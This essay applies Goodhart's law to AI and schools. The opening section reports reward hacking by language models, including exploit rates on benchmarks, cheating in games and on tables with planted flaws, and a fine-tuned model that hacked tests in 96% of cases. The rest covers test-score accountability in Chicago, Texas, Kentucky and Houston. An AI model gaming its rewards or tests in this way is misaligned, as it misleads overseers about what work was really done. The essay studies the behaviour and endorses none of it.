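In a synthetic experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained transformers of increasing size to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a function. The function was shaped like a bowl, much steeper in some directions than in others. Given the current position, the transformer had to write out the optimizer's next step. As the models grew, variance became most of the remaining error.

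Both parts of the error can shrink while incoherence rises. Suppose squared bias and variance are each 0.5 in a small model, and making the model 100 times larger cuts squared bias to 0.005 and variance to 0.05. The total error falls from 1 to 0.055, but incoherence rises from 50% to 91%. On this evidence, the researchers expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal.

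That expectation depends on training the models toward the right target. If the bowl's lowest point is in the wrong place, even a perfect imitator will end up there every time, and making it larger won't help. If this mistake adds 0.02 to the squared error in the example, that addition is 2% of the total for the small model and 27% for the model 100 times larger. After another hundredfold increase, it is 80%, if the other errors shrink at the same rate. So a misspecified objective could come to cause most of the error as models become more capable, even if most errors in today's models are inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues conclude that their results make research on reward hacking and misspecified goals relatively more important.

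This is closer to Yudkowsky's account than to matched capacity, because the error from the wrong objective doesn't shrink in larger models. But in the example that error stays the same size and only its share of the total error grows, whereas Yudkowsky expects a stronger optimizer to find worse flaws.

### Neither a peak nor a trend across models

When the available shortcuts stay the same, hacking rises fairly steadily as tasks get harder. Across models of different capability, these studies show neither a peak at matched capacity nor a consistent trend.

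In Thaman's results, the share of tasks solved and the exploit rate correlate at only about 0.26 across the thirteen models. Claude Opus 4.5 and o3 solved almost the same share of tasks, but one never used an exploit on the standard versions and the other used one 11.8% of the time. Roth and colleagues compared twelve models on a larger set of games. The correlation between how often a model cheated and how often it won without cheating is about 0.33, but it falls to 0.08 without Gemma 4, the model with the lowest win rate. The win rate is an imperfect measure of ability because it leaves out the games in which a model cheated, and those may have been the hardest.

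A model's tendency to cheat also varies greatly between benchmarks. In the games, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cheated less on average than Gemini 3.1 Pro (9.5% against 20.2%), but on the tables with planted flaws it cheated more (69.4% against 62.2%). Kimi K2.5 had by far the lowest rate on the tables, 20.8%, partly because it often recorded no experiments. In the runs where it recorded some, the rate was 46.8%. A low rate can mean that a model is honest, can't find the shortcut, or hardly tried.

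#### Differences in training

Training is the most serious confound. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero have the same architecture and initial training, but R1-Zero's later training relied on reinforcement learning. R1-Zero used exploits in 13.9% of cases and V3 in 0.6%. Thaman notes that their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does show that models with the same number of parameters can behave very differently.

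Khalifa and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison that measures the goal directly. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which contained hacks, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for passing the test. As hacking spread, the share of puzzles the model really solved fell. By the end, it hacked in 96% of cases, leaving at most 4% for genuine solutions. When they removed the examples with hacks and repeated the training, hacking stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles.

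The two runs had the same capacity, task and flawed reward, but completely different outcomes. Model size alone didn't predict hacking either. After training on the contaminated examples, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B hacked heavily, while Llama-3.1-8B hardly hacked. Among models that went straight to reinforcement learning, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Instruct learned to hack, but the 7-billion-parameter version didn't. With a larger share of bad examples, even Llama-3.2-3B reached a hacking rate of about 80%.

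Prompts can also change the rate. Prasad and colleagues found that warning agents against invalid methods cut GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8%, but the average over all seven agents fell only from 60.2% to 54.0%. A prompt doesn't change the number of parameters, so GPT-5.4's rate must have dropped because the model used its capacity differently.

#### Measuring capability

Plotting harm against capability also requires a reliable measure of capability. *SpecBench* uses MMLU scores, which are a crude guide to how well a model can build an operating system. Cheating can distort more demanding measures. Thaman points out that the test setup in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) doesn't check for cheating, so an agent that cheats on those software tasks gets a higher completion score. A model that cheats more would then look more capable, so cheating could appear to rise with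 capability for that reason alone.

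## Schools judged by test scores

Sohl-Dickstein thinks the strong version of Goodhart's law also explains failures in governments, markets and other institutions. His first example is schools, where the goal is to educate children well and the proxy is their scores on standardized tests. He argues that as schools get better at raising scores, they teach pupils to answer test questions "at the expense of the underlying skills". He offers no data and calls his list of examples "possibly facile".

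Researchers can check the claim by comparing scores on a high-stakes test, which carries rewards or penalties, with scores on a low-stakes test of the same subject. The strong version of the claim requires low-stakes scores to fall, not just to rise less than high-stakes scores. A low-stakes test is still a proxy for education, but teachers have much less reason to distort its scores.

### Chicago's promotion test

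In 1996–97 Chicago began holding back third, sixth and eighth graders who scored too low on the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. It also put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils met national norms in reading, and staff at schools that failed to improve could lose their jobs. In *Accountability, Incentives and Behavior*, Jacob (2002) compared Chicago's scores with its own earlier trend and with other Midwestern cities that had no such policy. Relative to those cities, Chicago gained about 0.35 standard deviations in math and 0.25 in reading. By comparison, cutting class sizes from 22 to 15 in a Tennessee experiment raised achievement by about 0.20.

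The gains were partly specific to the Iowa test. On an identical set of math questions, the share of correct answers rose by 3.9 percentage points for basic skills such as arithmetic, but by only 1.7 points for complex skills such as interpreting data. In reading, pupils improved by 3.6 points on the first fifth of the questions and by 6.7 points on the last fifth, which suggests that they kept trying longer.

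Chicago's pupils also took a state exam that didn't affect promotion or probation. Their scores on it kept rising, but no faster than before. Whether the policy harmed learning depends on what would have happened without it. After adjusting for differences in pupils and spending, Jacob found that Chicago's state scores rose by 0.05 to 0.18 standard deviations more than those of other urban districts in Illinois, depending on the grade and subject. If he also assumed that each district's earlier trend would have continued, the estimated effect ranged from −0.18 to 0.02. (These are standard deviations of school averages, so they aren't directly comparable with the Iowa gains.)

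The earlier trend may be a poor baseline, because the state exam used to have stakes of its own. Newspapers used the exam results to compare schools, and in 1995 the state began using them to put low-scoring schools on a watch list. Some of the earlier improvement may have come from preparing students for that exam, and schools would have stopped doing this once the Iowa test mattered more. So learning in Chicago may have slowed, but the state exam results are not clear evidence that it fell.

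Scores also rose in science and social studies, which didn't count towards promotion or probation. They rose by 0.08 and 0.05 standard deviations, compared with 0.23 in math and 0.17 in reading for the same grades.

Teachers also placed more pupils in special education, where scores often didn't count. By 1998 the share of pupils in special education was 14% to 24% above the earlier trend. Jacob and Levitt estimate that teachers or administrators cheat in at least 4–5% of elementary classrooms each year, and that small changes in incentives strongly affect the rate. But according to Jacob, the increase in cheating explains only a tiny part of Chicago's gains.

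### Texas and Kentucky

Texas pupils had to pass the state's test, the TAAS, to graduate from high school, and the state also used the scores in evaluating teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared the TAAS with the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal test with no stakes. Between 1994 and 1998, fourth graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 to 0.49 standard deviations on the TAAS, depending on the racial or ethnic group. On NAEP they rose by only 0.13 to 0.15, about as much as in the rest of the country.

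Texas did better in fourth-grade math, where its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 clearly exceeded the national ones. In eighth-grade math, Texas again improved only slightly more than the country. Learning rose in all three comparisons, though usually no faster than elsewhere. The NAEP gains may be slightly inflated, because Texas increasingly excluded pupils with disabilities from the test.

An earlier report from RAND, the research institute where Klein works, had praised Texas's NAEP results, and Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes the apparent contradiction between that report and Klein's findings. Carnoy (2000) points out that Texas and North Carolina made the largest average NAEP gains of any states from 1990. The dispute is about whether Texas improved more than other states, and neither side found that its scores fell.

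Klein and colleagues also gave other tests to about 2,000 fifth graders in 20 Texas schools. School averages on two of these, a science test and a math test with written answers, had a correlation of 0.78, but averages on that math test and the TAAS math test had a correlation of only 0.02. This result fits Strathern's version of the law, though with 20 schools, a true correlation as high as about 0.4 could easily produce it, and the schools weren't representative of Texas.

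In Kentucky, scores on the state test also rose sharply during the 1990s. Koretz and Barron's 1998 RAND study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, examined whether the gains reflected real learning or score inflation, and Klein and colleagues list it among the studies that found inflation. According to the Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*, the state's scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, stayed flat throughout the decade, and most of its NAEP scores rose slightly but by less than in other states. Even this very critical account describes a stall rather than a decline. Hoff (1999), in *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant*, reports that the NAEP gain in fourth-grade reading remained after a researcher adjusted for pupils who had been left out.

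Loveless (2005) judged the early evidence on test-based accountability to be positive, though researchers disagreed. No Child Left Behind, a 2002 law, extended this accountability to the whole country. Under the law, pressure on schools near the pass mark had neutral or positive effects on scores on low-stakes tests in reading, math and science.

### Paying for math in Houston

The clearest evidence of a fall comes from a randomized experiment in Houston, reported in *Multitasking, Dynamic Complementarities, and Incentives* (Fryer and Holden, 2013). Fryer and Holden paired 50 low-performing schools by score and randomly chose one school in each pair for a payment scheme. During the 2010–11 school year, fifth graders in the chosen schools earned $2 for each math objective they mastered in a computer program. Parents earned the same amount, plus $20 for each meeting with a teacher. Teachers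 received money for the meetings and could earn bonuses for their pupils' test scores.

Pupils in the paid schools mastered more than twice as many objectives as those in the other schools, an increase of 1.09 standard deviations. But their math scores on the state test rose by 0.08 standard deviations, partly because only 105 of the program's 152 objectives matched the state's math standards. Their reading scores fell by 0.08. On the Stanford 10, another standardized test, the payments had no detectable effect on math and lowered reading scores by 0.10.

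Random assignment shows what would have happened without the payments, so this is net harm to reading. Whether the pupils' education got worse overall depends on how much math is worth relative to reading. On the state test, the gain in math and the loss in reading roughly cancel, while the Stanford 10 shows a loss and no offsetting gain.

The averages also combine very different results for pupils with high and low earlier scores. On the state test, the highest fifth gained 0.23 standard deviations in math and lost nothing in reading. The lowest fifth mastered more objectives too, but their state test scores didn't improve in math and fell by 0.17 standard deviations in reading.

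### How a bonus for one task reduces another

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain how paying for one kind of work can damage another. Wang and Huang later adapted this kind of model to AI evaluation. Holmstrom and Milgrom begin with teachers, who divide their effort between basic skills, which a test can measure, and higher-order thinking, which it can't. In the simplest version, the burden of a teacher's work depends only on her total effort, and she enjoys the work enough to do a certain number of hours without a bonus.

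Suppose a teacher willingly works 40 hours a week, and her teaching is worth the square root of the hours she spends on basic skills plus the square root of the hours she spends on thinking. On a fixed salary she doesn't mind how she divides her time, so she follows the school's wishes and spends 20 hours on each. Her teaching is then worth about 8.9.

Now the school adds a bonus for every point on the test. Moving an hour from thinking to basic skills takes the teacher no extra effort and earns her money, so she stops teaching thinking and spends all her hours on basic skills. Even if she works 44 hours a week because of the bonus, her teaching is worth only 6.6, although she spends more than twice as many hours on basic skills as before. She would have to spend 80 hours a week on basic skills to make up for the lost lessons in thinking.

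Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is so important that the work is worthless without it, the best contract has a fixed wage and no bonus. In less extreme cases, some bonus may help. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus for an hour's worth of measured teaching is

B₁ − d × B₂.

Here B₁ and B₂ are the values of another hour of measured and unmeasured teaching, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable, the best bonus is half of B₁ when d is 0.5 and zero when d is 1. But d can be negative if teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach thinking, and the best bonus is then larger than B₁.

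So the model doesn't predict that testing always makes education worse. The harm also depends on what test preparation replaces. According to Education Next, which applies Holmstrom's work to schools, students lose a lot from three weeks of preparation if their teachers would otherwise have taught well, and much less if they wouldn't have.

### When limited effort resembles matched capacity

Whether the teacher's limited hours resemble a shortage of capacity depends on how the bonus works. Suppose the school replaces the bonus for every point with a fixed sum for reaching a target, which takes 30 hours of teaching basic skills. Suppose also that teachers work only the hours they willingly give, and use any time not needed for the bonus as the school would like. The table shows the value of their teaching by the number of hours they willingly work.

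| Hours | Fixed salary | Bonus for reaching the target | Bonus for every point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 40 | 8.9 | 8.6 | 6.3 |
| 60 | 11.0 | 11.0 | 7.7 |

With the target, the results follow the pattern Sohl-Dickstein describes. A teacher with 20 hours can't reach the target, so she teaches normally. A teacher with 30 hours can reach it only by giving up everything else, and her pupils end up worse off than those of the teacher with 20. A teacher with 60 hours reaches it and still teaches thinking for 30 hours.

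With a bonus for every point, there is no recovery because all the extra hours go to basic skills. The loss compared with a fixed salary grows from 1.9 to 3.2. As with the cleaning robot, a ceiling on the reward helps only if the spare capacity is used well.

Teaching to a test differs from curve fitting in two other ways. The ten-parameter curve does harm only when it has errors to magnify, but the teacher neglects pupils' thinking skills even if the test is perfectly accurate. She also responds to the size of the reward, which has no direct counterpart in a fitted curve. When Fryer and Holden temporarily raised the payment per objective from $2 to $4 and later to $6, pupils went from mastering about 2 objectives a week to 3.5 and then 5.8. So incentives can increase effort as well as redirect it, and a school can reduce the redirection by paying less, without changing anyone's capacity.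 The closest equivalent in statistics is a penalty on large weights.

Evidence from real schools gives the matched-capacity explanation little support. In Houston the strongest pupils avoided the loss in reading, as we would expect if they had ability to spare. But they earned $2 for every objective, however many they had already mastered, so spare ability alone shouldn't have protected their reading. Fryer and Holden's own model attributes the difference to how much pupils gain from each hour of effort and how easily they can replace one task with the other. In this model, stronger pupils may neglect the unpaid subject either more or less than weaker ones.

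Chicago's policy did have pass marks. If matched capacity caused the harm, schools close to the 15% mark should have lost the most on the state exam, because they could pass only by neglecting other things. But in schools where fewer than 20% of pupils met national norms, state scores showed no significant change from their earlier trend. In schools where over 40% did, which were in little danger of probation, scores fell about 0.13 to 0.14 standard deviations below trend. This is roughly the opposite of what the explanation predicts, though the groups are too broad to rule out that losses peaked close to the mark, and the fall in the higher-scoring schools was not significant when Jacob compared them with other districts.

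### Restricting capacity or increasing it

When the bonus has a target, the teacher with 30 hours in the table would do better with either 20 or 40, so either of Sohl-Dickstein's opposite remedies could help her. But cutting another teacher's hours from 60 to 30 would halve the value of the teaching, and increasing hours from 20 to 30 would also lower it. So a policymaker has to know whether an institution is above or below the match, and nobody has measured this for a school.

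His examples of restricting capacity include limits on campaign spending and a cap of ten people per lobbying group. Spending limits could work well where candidates spend mostly to cancel out each other's advertising. The cap on group size is easier to evade, because a group of a hundred people could split into ten groups with the same aim.

Increasing capacity is supposed to remove the trade-off between the proxy and the goal. The best example given is basic research on clean energy, which could let an economy grow without polluting as much. The research adds a less harmful way to reach the same target, as extra parameters do in curve fitting. People still need a reason to choose the clean option, such as a lower price.

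His other examples are weaker. He imagines abolishing all privacy so that everyone can trust everyone else, but he himself calls the result dystopian, and it would give people more information without improving their aims. He also proposes many more kinds of complex financial instruments, based on a loose analogy with ecosystems, which he thinks complexity makes stable.

In the last column of the table, every extra hour goes to the test, which supports Sohl-Dickstein's warning against blindly strengthening institutions that pursue misaligned goals. Chicago gave schools on probation some extra resources and closer monitoring. Jacob and Lars Lefgren compared schools just above and just below the cutoff and found that this help had no effect on math or reading scores. That is weak evidence against adding capacity, because the help may have been too small to matter.

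Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs instead. One teacher could teach basic skills and earn a bonus, while another teaches thinking on a fixed salary. If each works 40 hours, their combined teaching is worth 12.6, compared with 8.9 if both earn the bonus and spend all 80 hours on basic skills. Splitting the work protects the unmeasured task without adding capacity, provided schools can separate the two kinds of teaching.

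### Noise, friction and early stopping

Sohl-Dickstein also suggests borrowing other methods that reduce overfitting. Schools could add noise by giving tests at random times, so that pupils study the subject instead of cramming. Institutions could add friction by making extreme behaviour harder, or they could stop optimizing when a separate measure starts to worsen. Schools have tried similar methods, but rarely in a way that shows whether they work.

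Varying the questions slightly doesn't seem to be enough. Chicago never used the same form of the Iowa test two years in a row, but the gains were still largely specific to that test. Texas wrote new questions every year, but their format and content changed so little that pupils could practise for them. Klein and colleagues recommend drawing questions from banks of thousands, and occasionally giving an independent test to check whether gains are real. The Texas data can't show whether these measures would work.

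A report for Kentucky lawmakers recommended delaying the rewards for improved scores, which is a kind of friction. Teachers would have had to wait at least two years for their money, and some educators feared that the program would lose credibility and momentum as a result (Education Week, 1998).

Kentucky also abandoned its test after six years, but this only slightly resembles early stopping. Education Week (2001) reports that critics objected to the lack of national comparisons and to inaccurate scores, not to a fall in learning. The legislature replaced the test with another accountability system, so the optimization continued with a new proxy.

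Real early stopping would require a trustworthy second measure that schools could check often. NAEP is a poor fit because it doesn't test every subject every year or report results for individual schools. The effect of stopping also depends on the kind of harm. Pollock's *Teaching to the Test* quotes an account of a Kenyan program that rewarded teachers for test scores. Teachers held more exam preparation sessions but didn't come to work more often. Scores rose at first but fell back to the level of the comparison group by the end of the program, so the pupils ended up no worse than the others.

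A school can't return a child to an earlier state, the way a machine learning researcher who trains a network for too long can go back to a copy saved before it got worse. Two years after the Houston payments ended, the pupils with the highest earlier scores were still 0.27 standard deviations ahead in math, while those with the lowest were 0.22 behind in reading.
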